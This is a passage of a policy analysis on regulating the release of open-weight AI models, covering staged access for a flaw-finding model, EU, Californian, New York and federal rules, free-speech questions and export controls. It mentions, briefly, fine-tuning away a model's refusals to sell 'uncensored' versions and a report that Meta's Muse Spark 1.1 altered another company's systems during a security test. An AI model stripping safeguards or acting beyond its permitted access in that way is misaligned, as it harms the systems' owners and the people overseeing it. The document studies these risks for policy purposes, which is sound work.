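Suppose a tutoring program scores 1 for capability, consequences and use, but can act for long periods without supervision and spend money. It might score 3 for autonomy, which alone would put it in the top tier. This rule stops a developer from using a harmless purpose to excuse a dangerous ability. But autonomy depends partly on the software around a model. Someone can download a lower-tier model and use it to build an agent that belongs in a higher tier, and the body that rated the model may never find out. Toh and Jain also set no date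 for reviewing a rating, so a model could stay closed even after equally capable models are available to everyone.

Tse and colleagues come closest to solving that problem. They weigh three sources of danger (where people will use a model, who might misuse it, and what it can do after modification) against society's ability to withstand the harm. A model that is too dangerous today could become acceptable once hospitals have improved their security, for example. They also set a lower limit on ability for open models than for closed ones, because a developer can still monitor a closed model. The framework's weakness is that developers make this judgement without a formula and have a commercial interest in the answer. A companion document supplies the "red lines", the outcomes the framework treats as unacceptable, but an outsider would still find it hard to prove that a developer had judged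 a model wrongly.

A legislature could combine the best parts of these approaches by having an independent body, as in *MAIAM*, rate each model by the worst a capable attacker could do with it and review the rating as defences improve. The body would need the power to lower ratings as well as raise them, or the list of restricted models would only grow.

### Working through a model that finds software flaws

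Mythos Preview is a good test of these options because Anthropic has published results from its first weeks. Releasing smaller versions first would have helped little because they would probably have missed many of the flaws. A general API would have helped attackers too. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026) that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely. Sending out the weights would have helped defenders who need to keep their data private, but one leak could have given attackers the model before anyone had fixed the flaws. That leaves vetted access through the developer's servers as the best way to start.

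The first users should be those whose fixes protect the most other people. Using Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Together, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May.

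Many people who maintain important software were not partners. Anthropic helped some of them without giving them access to the model, by scanning over 1,000 open-source projects itself. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Human reviewers checked 1,752 of these and judged that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Such checks take time, but without them volunteers would have to deal with hundreds of false or exaggerated reports.

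The volunteers still could not keep up. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed only 75 (14%). Anthropic expected more fixes soon and thought it had missed some in its count, but some maintainers had asked it to slow down its reporting. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Giving more people access to the model would not solve this, because they would mostly find more flaws for the same overworked volunteers to fix.

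These figures also help to decide when a developer could publish the weights. By convention, someone who finds a flaw keeps the details private for 90 days or, if a fix arrives sooner, until about 45 days after the fix. The table applies this convention to an imaginary model whose vetted users finish searching for flaws after two months.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Vetted software makers start searching |
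| 60 | They find and report the last serious flaw |
| 74 | Its maintainer releases a fix, after the two weeks that Anthropic gives as an average |
| 119 | The finder publishes the details, 45 days after the fix |
| 150 | If there is still no fix, the finder publishes the details anyway |
| 180 | Users have had another month to protect themselves, and the developer can publish the weights |

Six months falls within the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking. It is also the low end of the forecast Anthropic made in June that many others would have similar models within six to 12 months. If a developer waits much longer, attackers may therefore already have an open model that is just as good.

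The schedule fails if maintainers still have a long queue of unfixed flaws on day 180, because attackers could use the weights to find them. The developer could instead promise to publish once maintainers have fixed, say, 90% of the serious flaws and users have had a month to install the updates. A government could bring that date forward by paying maintainers, which would probably improve security more than vetting more users.

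But if the model keeps finding new flaws, the developer might never reach 90%. An independent tester should therefore check about every two months whether the restriction still serves a purpose. The tester could take flaws that the closed model found and maintainers have since fixed, and give the best open models the old versions of the software that still contain them. If the open models find most of these flaws too, attackers already have much of the ability, and there is little reason to keep withholding the weights. The test should use only flaws whose details were still private when the open models were trained, since a model trained on a description of a flaw may remember it.

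## Write legal duties for those who publish weights

A developer that voluntarily limits a model to vetted users can change its mind as soon as a competitor publishes something similar. To make a form of access last, legislators have to write it into law, but every way of doing so leaves some people unregulated.

| Option | What the developer must do | Who could slip outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its safety plans and report incidents | Developers below the size limit, and those who honestly describe weak precautions |
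| Mandatory testing | Test the model before release and give officials the results | Developers below the limit, and anyone who modifies the model later |
| Licence to release | Get official approval before publishing the weights | Anonymous or foreign publishers, and whoever leaks a copy |
| Liability for foreseeable misuse | Pay for harm that it should have expected and could have prevented | Developers too poor to pay, and those whose model nobody can link to the harm |
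| Exemption for open models | Little or nothing | Any developer willing to publish its weights |

A law that requires testing stops a dangerous release only if it also specifies what happens after a bad result. A licence requirement stops one by letting an official refuse the licence, but it gives that official the kind of power over developers that caused the dispute in June 2026.

Liability lets the developer, who knows the model best, decide whether to release it. It works better against large companies than small ones. If a model helps someone cause $1 billion of damage and its developer owns $20 million, the victims can recover at most 2% of their losses from the developer, which has little financial reason to guard against harm beyond $20 million. Compulsory insurance would help, though insurers would struggle to price a catastrophe that has never happened. Victims would also have to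 show which model was used, which is hard if the attacker ran a private copy. Liability therefore suits frequent, moderate harms better than rare disasters.

### What the EU excuses, and when the excuse ends

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and offers it in Europe. As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

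The official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives these providers four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act exempts free and open-source models from the first two. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* adds that developers of these models don't have to appoint an EU representative if they are based outside the EU. They must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary.

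Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. The developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Meta's noncommercial licence for LLaMA would have failed this test. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a developer also fails it by charging for commercial use or collecting downloaders' personal data for anything except security. A developer that sends weights only to approved researchers loses the exemption too, even though this is more careful than publishing them. But the Act doesn't require developers to publish the training data itself, so it can treat a model as open source even if the Open Source Initiative would not.

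The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that being transparent and openly licensed is not a sufficient reason to excuse such a model from the Act. A model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 51, which the German firm DATUREX reproduces, also lets the Commission designate a model below this threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model doesn't present a systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.

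Providers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Once the weights are published, protecting them is pointless, and the developer may never hear about an incident on someone else's server. The duty to reduce risks matters most. The Act doesn't ban publication, but a developer that relies on refusals anyone can remove will find it hard to show that it has reduced the risk. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act's timetable allowed the Commission to fine providers from August 2026.

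Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* says this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the computing power used for the original, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

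Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the new provider's duties cover only the modification. A hospital that crossed the limit would have to summarise its own training data but not the original developer's. But anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the limit takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

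### Why SB 1047 alarmed open-model developers

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large models. Developers of open models objected to two requirements. The bill required a developer to be able to shut down its model fully, and the early wording seemed to include copies on other people's computers. It also made developers responsible for preventing disasters caused by derivative models. A company that published weights could do neither reliably, so many people read the bill as a ban on publishing large models.

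Wiener narrowed both parts. The shutdown duty was limited to models the developer controlled. A company that spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model would itself become responsible for the resulting model. In August 2024, further amendments removed the criminal penalty for false statements to the state, dropped a planned agency, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". The final bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train.

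The amendments dealt with the shutdown problem but only part of the problem with derivatives. If a criminal spent $2 million turning a public model into a weapon, the original developer would still have had to show that it had taken reasonable care to prevent this. That duty was heavy but not impossible to meet. A year later, OpenAI tested gpt-oss against an attacker with a seven-figure budget, below the bill's $10 million limit.

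Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. His objection applies to any law that relies on a size threshold, and isn't a reason to give developers of open models fewer duties than others.

### The state laws that followed

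A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced most of SB 1047's demands with disclosure requirements. The law took effect in January 2026. Developers' main duties, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, are to publish and maintain safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that the final version uses California's thresholds. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must provide a transparency report when deploying a model and report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours in some cases.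 Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also register, publish a safety framework and send regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither SB 53 nor RAISE exempts developers who publish their weights, and neither bans publication. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York requires a developer's framework to explain how it protects unpublished weights. California has a similar requirement. The duty to protect the weights therefore ends when the developer publishes them, so the laws must otherwise rely on developers disclosing the risks before release.

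Under RAISE, anyone can report a suspected incident to the state's new AI office, according to Infobae. This suits open models particularly well, because a hospital that suffers an attack could alert officials even if the developer knows nothing about it. But Hochul is also considering requiring "kill switches" that isolate or turn off an out-of-control model. Unless she limits this requirement to systems the developer controls, as Wiener eventually did, New York will repeat the dispute over SB 1047.

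Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers, its requirements are similar to California's but add independent audits of compliance. An audit of an open-weight model is most useful before release, when the auditor can still catch a promised test that the developer skipped.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it means for published weights |
|---|---|---|
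| EU AI Act | In force | Less paperwork if the licence is free and open, unless the model has systemic risk |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Would have made developers take care over derivatives too |
| California SB 53 | In force | Disclosure duties whether or not the developer publishes |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Disclosure duties whether or not the developer publishes |
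| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with independent audits |
| US federal review | Voluntary | Leaves out open-weight models, according to press reports |

According to Mondaq, New York's law conflicts with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law to replace state rules, so Congress could still override all three.

### The federal review that leaves out open weights

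President Trump's executive order of June 2026 invited developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that agencies including the National Security Agency would build a classified benchmark to decide which models the review covers. David Sacks said the order was meant only for models with a major advance in hacking ability, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

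Officials discussed the detailed framework with AI companies on 4 August. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, cites people familiar with the matter who said the review would cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported the exemption for open models. The details are hard to check because the administration had still not published the framework in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

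MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group called the Little Tech Association against a different proposal, to restrict Chinese open models. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but he thinks a developer should have to reduce a model's risks whether or not it publishes the weights. In August, Meta disclosed that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta was then planning to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy saw no reason why this should excuse the new version from the same tests.

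A government review can test what an open-weight model does without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. People who defend the exemption argue that a review would be pointless because users can remove whatever safeguards the government approves, and such testing is a better reply to them than MacCarthy's. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around closed models' safeguards, through distillation or fine-tuning. That reply is weak because a closed developer can at least cut off the people who do it.

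Defenders also argue that a government can't enforce the result of a review. Tony Peng, a reporter MacCarthy quotes, says a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, while bad actors abroad would still download the weights. MacCarthy answers that most people get or run large models through companies such as Hugging Face, Amazon and Google, which are subject to American law, so a ban would make a dangerous model harder to get, as bans on guns and stolen credit cards do. He accepts that foreign companies are a gap and wants to close it through cooperation with China. But Peng's objection applies only to weights that are already public. If an American developer has to submit its model for review before publishing it, the government can act while only that developer has the weights.

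The exemption makes more sense if open models stay behind closed ones. Officials would learn little from an open model that trails the leaders in hacking by several months that they hadn't already learned from the closed ones, and its developer may be much smaller than OpenAI. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* warns that compulsory testing, which OpenAI supports, would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut out cheaper Chinese models.

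But then the exemption is unnecessary, because a review limited to the models best at hacking would leave out weaker open models anyway. The exemption makes a difference only when an open model is among the best, which is when officials would most want to examine it. It also rewards the wrong choice, because a developer with a very capable model can avoid the review by publishing the weights, the one form of release that nobody can reverse. The government could protect small developers by keeping the ability threshold and dropping the exemption.

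### Two developers near the thresholds

Compute thresholds are popular because developers can predict before training whether a law will apply to them. Two hypothetical cases show the drawback of this certainty.

Suppose a company plans to train an open model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That would exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the company cuts the plan to 9.5 × 10^24. It still has to publish a training summary and adopt a copyright policy, but if its licence is free and open, it is exempt from nearly all the EU's other duties for such models. It has no duties under SB 53 or RAISE, because its training compute is far below their threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

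The company gives up very little. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, the cut costs it

8 × log₂(1.2 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 2.7 months.

It could wait less than three months and train an equally good model below the threshold. At the same rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need only 10^25 in a little over two years, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering abilities that once worried legislators. Epoch AI's estimates suggest this can happen faster. A threshold set at half the computing power used to train GPT-5 would have covered GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as well.

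Distillation also helps a developer stay below a threshold. The first version of RAISE covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The final definition that Mondaq quotes counts only the operations used in training.

The company can't escape regulation by training in stages. Orrick explains that the EU treats everything the original provider does to a model as part of the same model. So if the company adds 6 × 10^24 FLOP after release, the total rises to 1.55 × 10^25 and crosses the threshold. New York also counts the developer's later fine-tuning.

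The Commission's power to designate smaller models is a good answer to this kind of evasion, but the Commission needs to know about a model before its weights are public. Legislators could require a short test of dangerous abilities for any open model trained with at least a tenth of the threshold compute, and impose full duties on the developers of models that fail. This would burden more developers, so the test would have to require little work, perhaps a few days using software that a public institute supplies.

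In the second case, a small firm downloads a public model with 100 billion weights, which its developer trained on 50 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the FLOP used in training at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. The original training therefore took

6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP,

and the firm would become a provider in the EU if it used more than 10^25. It fine-tunes the model on 300 million tokens, as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack on filtered models. This takes

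6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^8 = 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP,

about one 55,000th of the limit. If the firm didn't know how much computing power the original had needed, it would still be about 18,000 times below the fallback limit.

That result is sensible if the firm is teaching the model to summarise contracts, but it also applies if the firm is removing the model's refusals so that it can sell an "uncensored" version. The underlying EU test would arguably cover the firm in the second case, because removing a dangerous model's safeguards can significantly change its systemic risk. PPC Land calls the one-third figure "indicative", which leaves the Commission some room to depart from it. A small firm reading the guidelines would still reasonably conclude that it had no duties as a provider.

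American state law does not cover the firm either. RAISE applies to people who themselves use, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on a model, and the firm has used a tiny fraction of that.

A limit low enough to cover the seller of uncensored models would also cover thousands of harmless firms, so it would be better to base the duty on what a firm does. A law could forbid people to distribute a version of a high-risk model after deliberately disabling its safeguards, with an exception for security researchers who share it privately. The ban should require intent because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident. The original developer should still have to test for this kind of modification before release, since it is easy to foresee and the person who does it may be impossible to find.

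### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, a developer might use the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, to challenge a restriction on publishing weights. Courts there are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that block speech before it happens, and a requirement to get a licence before publishing could be one.

The best-known precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, needed the government's permission to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999. It held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, can be protected speech because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other. The ruling did not cover object code, the version that machines run. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. SAN's *The US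 has classified code as weapons before* reports that the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, so the case never produced a final appellate ruling.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights resemble object code because even an expert can't understand billions of numbers by reading them, and people share them mainly to make machines work. He borrows an answer from the legal scholar Orin Kerr to the possible objection that weights express information about the model. Kerr's argument is that a padlock is the best way to show how that padlock works, but if this made it speech, the First Amendment would cover everything.

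Rozenshtein allows that a ban on sharing weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, just as the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game. But he thinks most users can rely on a hosted service instead. That argument is weaker for users who can't send confidential data to a host, or whose government has cut off the service.

Others disagree about how much protection models deserve. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity, so courts should treat them as "pure speech" and apply their strictest test to any regulation. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, accepting that some laws on weights might be unconstitutional but denying that safety laws generally are. Rozenshtein has the better argument about the weights themselves, but the Supreme Court has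 never ruled on whether software is speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, therefore recommends building speech protections into any licensing scheme, whichever side is right.

Mark and Scher (2025) support requiring approval for dangerous models. In *Governing AI R&D*, they think weights are probably not speech but advise legislators to assume that weights have strong protection as speech. They list four safeguards that courts require when a licence restricts speech. The table applies them to a licence for publishing weights.

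| Safeguard | How a licensing law could provide it |
|---|---|
| Clear standards | Officials publish the tests and the pass mark before anyone applies |
| A prompt decision | The agency has a fixed deadline, and only a judge can extend it |
| Review by a court | The developer can appeal, and a judge can examine secret evidence |
| The government must justify a refusal | The developer hands over its test results, but the agency has to show why they rule out publication |

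The American restrictions of June 2026 would have fallen well short of these standards, because the government published neither its reasons nor its criteria for choosing customers. A classified benchmark would also be a problem if the federal review became compulsory, because developers can't know whether they meet a standard they aren't allowed to see. Officials could keep the test questions secret, to stop developers from training on them, while publishing the abilities being tested and the score that leads to a refusal.

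Even with these safeguards, the government would have to justify the restriction. If judges decided that a licence targets what a model does, regardless of the ideas it expresses, the government would have to show that the rule is substantially related to an important interest. Courts have upheld several software rules on similar grounds. In 2001, for example, an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

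The test would be harder to pass if judges thought the licence targeted the content of speech. They might, because an official who checks whether a model explains how to make a virus is judging its text. The government would then need a compelling interest and a rule that restricts little more than necessary. Mark and Scher think the government could meet this standard for biological weapons. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups even in peaceful skills, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. But that ban covered help given directly to named groups, while a developer publishes weights for everyone. The government would therefore do better to restrict only models that fail a specific test for weapons or cyberattacks. Mark and Scher expect some courts to find the danger of losing control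 of AI too abstract.

Congress would also have to create the licence. Mark and Scher argue that American courts won't let an agency claim such a large power under an older, vaguer law. They also worry that agencies write rules too slowly for AI. Congress could put the four safeguards in the statute and let the agency change only the tests and thresholds, with a short public comment period each time.

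## Decide how to treat exports and foreign models

A licensing law binds only the developers that a country's courts can reach. If a developer elsewhere publishes a model with the same abilities, anyone can download it, including people in the country with the strict law. Governments therefore also try to control what crosses their borders, such as weights going out, foreign models coming in, and the chips that foreign developers need. The United States and China have both written export controls for weights, and both struggled to decide how to treat weights that anyone can download.

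### The American control on closed weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most American export controls, announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of the rule dealt with chips, but it also added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the list of controlled exports, under the code ECCN 4E091.

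Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that the control covered the weights of a closed model if its training, including any fine-tuning, had taken at least 10^26 operations. A company would have needed a licence to send those weights to any country. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) lists 18 foreign destinations, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, for which BIS expected to approve applications. It expected to refuse most others. The rule also applied to weights produced abroad on chips subject to American export law, so a company could not avoid it by training in a foreign data centre. BIS did not think any model had reached the 10^26 threshold yet.

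Published weights were exempt from export controls. American export law generally excludes information that anyone can get. Export licensing would also be hard to apply to public downloads, because officials assess the recipient and a public download has no particular recipient. Mondaq notes that the exemption depended on the terms of a model's licence, so a developer that sent weights only to approved researchers might still have needed an export licence.

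BIS also exempted closed models that people could roughly match with published ones. A closed model needed no licence if it had taken fewer operations to train than the largest published model. A closed model built on published weights was also exempt if the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher.

These exemptions gave foreign developers some influence over American law. If a Chinese company had published a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, an American company could have exported a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 without a licence, whatever BIS thought of its abilities. That would make sense if the number of training operations measured ability well, because there is little point in restricting exports of a model when a more capable one is free to download.

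But the number of training operations is a poor measure of ability. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations by October 2026, a fifth of the American threshold. Yet Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models in general ability. If the rule had been in force, K3's release would not have exempted any American model, so American companies would still have needed licences to export closed models that foreign customers could replace with K3 for many purposes.

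The control was never tested in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to the congressional watchdog GAO. That month, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports. BIS formally withdrew it through a new rule on chips, released on 16 November 2026 and effective three days later.

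### China's three tests

China's commerce and science ministries released their own draft on 16 October 2026. It would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of controlled exports, banning the export of 14 and requiring a licence for the other 26. According to ChinaTalk, companies would need a licence to export an advanced model's weights or its developer's private know-how, such as source code, versions saved during training, and methods for making a model train or run faster. A model would count as advanced if it met any one of three tests.

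| Test | Chinese models that meet it | How a developer could stay outside it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 operations in training | None released by 20 October 2026 | Use computing power more efficiently |
| At least two trillion weights | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8 | Build a model with 1.9 trillion |
| In the global top ten | Depends on the ranking | Hard to plan for, because the draft names no ranking |

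The computing test uses the same threshold as California and New York. It has little effect in China for now because developers there don't have enough chips to reach the threshold.

The size test fits Chinese models better. Many of them use a design called mixture of experts, in which a model activates only a small part of its weights for each piece of text. Suppose a model has 2.5 trillion weights but uses only 50 billion at a time, and its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, counting only the active weights, the training takes

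6 × 5 × 10^10 × 4 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is about an eighth of the computing threshold, although the model easily meets the size test. As of October, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.AI had all kept their models below two trillion weights. ChinaTalk expects their next models to exceed that size, but the companies could choose to stop just short of it.

The ranking test gives officials the most discretion. It covers any model that reaches the top ten on any of several measures, including overall performance, specialised tasks, safety, training efficiency and usage. The draft refers to "mainstream" testing organisations without naming them, and their rankings often disagree. If three organisations each ranked models on five measures, there would be 150 top-ten places. The best models would take many of them, but a cheap and popular model with modest abilities could qualify on usage alone.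 A model might also come under the rule without changing, if a competitor dropped out of the top ten. Ranking models by ability is better than setting a fixed number of operations because it keeps up with progress, but developers need to know whose ranking counts and on what date.

### Registration, APIs and the question of publishing

One part of the Chinese announcement took effect immediately and requires companies to register exports of the 40 technologies in advance until the new catalogue is in force. Companies must also register exports that have already begun. The rule applies when they sell the technology abroad, license it to someone abroad or put it under a foreign owner's control, and the ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk knows of no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and thinks the government wants to see what companies export before it decides what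 to license.

The rule on foreign owners follows a dispute over Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. Under the draft, officials could block a similar sale through export law, so a company could not escape Chinese control by moving its headquarters.

Selling access through an API doesn't clearly fall under any of these cases. A foreign customer of a hosted model gets its answers but none of the weights, code or methods listed in the draft. The ministry could still add API access to the list. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, which relays a July CNBC report, says Beijing was separately considering limits on foreign access to its leading models. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights and sold foreigners API access instead,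 Beijing would gain the power Washington used in June to cut off foreign users.

It is also unclear whether a developer that publishes weights is exporting them. An open licence gives foreigners the right to use the technology, so publication could count as licensing it abroad. But there is no foreign buyer or negotiated contract. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to publishing a model or to sharing code within a corporate group. Developers have to judge for themselves whether to report a release.

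Whether publishing weights counts as an export matters because the ministry has said that the controls do not cover technology that is already public. If publishing is not an export, a developer can avoid the licence requirement by publishing its weights, as it could have done under the American rule. If publishing is an export, Beijing can stop a new model before its release but has no control over it afterwards. Meanwhile, developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

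The ministries took comments until 15 November and can change any of these provisions in the final catalogue. Anyone who depends on Chinese models should check the current text before planning around the draft.

Legal wording may matter less in China than it would in the United States. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), written two months before the draft, argues that the government can use legal or other means to stop Chinese companies from releasing weights. It allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials presumably found the risk acceptable. Webster says China benefits from these releases in several ways, including users around the world, investor attention and pressure on expensive American competitors. He thinks officials could change their minds if models get better at hacking. He doubts that fear of dissidents would have the same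 effect, because anyone who used a model to organise against the government would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor users.

ChinaTalk divides the draft's controls into those that protect intellectual property and those that protect state security. Protecting foreigners from misuse is a different aim, so an official could refuse a licence for a harmless model because its methods are valuable, or approve a dangerous one because China has already prepared for it. Other governments should therefore not treat a Chinese licence as evidence that a model is safe. The draft could still slow proliferation as a side effect. Most leading open models come from China, so open models would probably fall further behind closed ones if Beijing stopped companies from publishing their best models.

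### What Washington has proposed for Chinese models

American politicians have also tried to keep Chinese models out. Their proposals differ mainly in whom they would bind.

| Proposal | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Import ban, January 2025 | Bill | Anyone who imports AI technology or intellectual property developed in China |
| Ban in federal agencies, June 2025 | Bill | Federal agencies |
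| Defence act for 2026 | Law | Government users of certain products, such as DeepSeek |
| Defence bill for 2027, section 1651 | Senate committee's version, June 2026 | Users and suppliers in the Defense Department |
| House committees' report, November 2026 | Recommendations | Federal agencies, their contractors and operators of critical infrastructure |

Senator Josh Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025) proposed the broadest restriction, an import ban that would have taken effect 180 days after enactment. If a download counts as an import, the ban would have applied to a student who downloaded a free model, and officials could have enforced it only by monitoring people's downloads. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that an outright ban on freely available models might also violate the First Amendment. The Decoder has since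 reported that the Trump administration favours selective bans over blanket restrictions. A separate House bill, described in The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, would have the government consider sanctions on companies that distil American models without permission.

Rules on what the government buys avoid most of these problems, because the government can choose its own software without telling anyone else what to download. Chan and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security both suggested that the government discourage companies it does business with from using Chinese AI, and publish what officials learn about the security risks.

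Congress has moved to restrict the federal government's use of foreign AI. *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* (Associated Press, 2025) reports that members of both parties proposed to exclude all AI systems controlled by foreign adversaries from federal use. Some agencies and several states had already banned DeepSeek from government devices. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) list a ban on certain foreign AI products among the provisions of the defence act for 2026. They compare the ban to the 2019 act, which effectively stopped the government from using equipment from the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE.

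*Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the U.S. Senate committee's defence bill for 2027, has a section titled "Improvements regarding guidance and prohibition on use of certain artificial intelligence". The House and Senate must agree on one text before the bill becomes law, so this section may change or disappear.

According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the Republican chairmen of two House committees asked in November 2026 for a ban on Chinese models in government systems and federal contract work. They also wanted to remove the models from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure and stop people from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. Their report found that Chinese models were widespread in American business but that the extent of their use was hard to track. One reason is that a company can build a product on a Chinese model and sell it under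 its own name.

### A Chinese model under an American name

Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This is legal, but it is unclear whether a ban on Chinese models would cover Anysphere's model.

Suppose an American start-up downloads Kimi K3, fine-tunes it to write software, renames it and offers it to a federal agency through an API on American servers. The start-up has no Chinese owner and no contract with Moonshot AI beyond the public licence.

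| Wording of the ban | Does it cover the renamed model? |
|---|---|
| Products made by DeepSeek | No |
| Products of companies that are based in China or controlled by its government | No, because the seller is American |
| Models developed in China | Unclear, because the last stage of development took place in the United States |
| Chinese models and any model made by changing their weights | Yes |
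| The same, plus models trained on Chinese models' answers | Yes, but it may also cover many American models |

A ban on AI models based on company ownership would miss the start-up, whose only connection to China is a file it downloaded. Section 1635 of the Senate's bill, which concerns technology suppliers that share software flaws with certain foreign governments, contains a definition that would leave this gap if it were used for AI models. It covers companies organised or based in a country of concern, companies that such a country owns or controls, and related companies. Any government shareholding in a private company is enough to meet the ownership test, but the start-up would still fall outside the definition.

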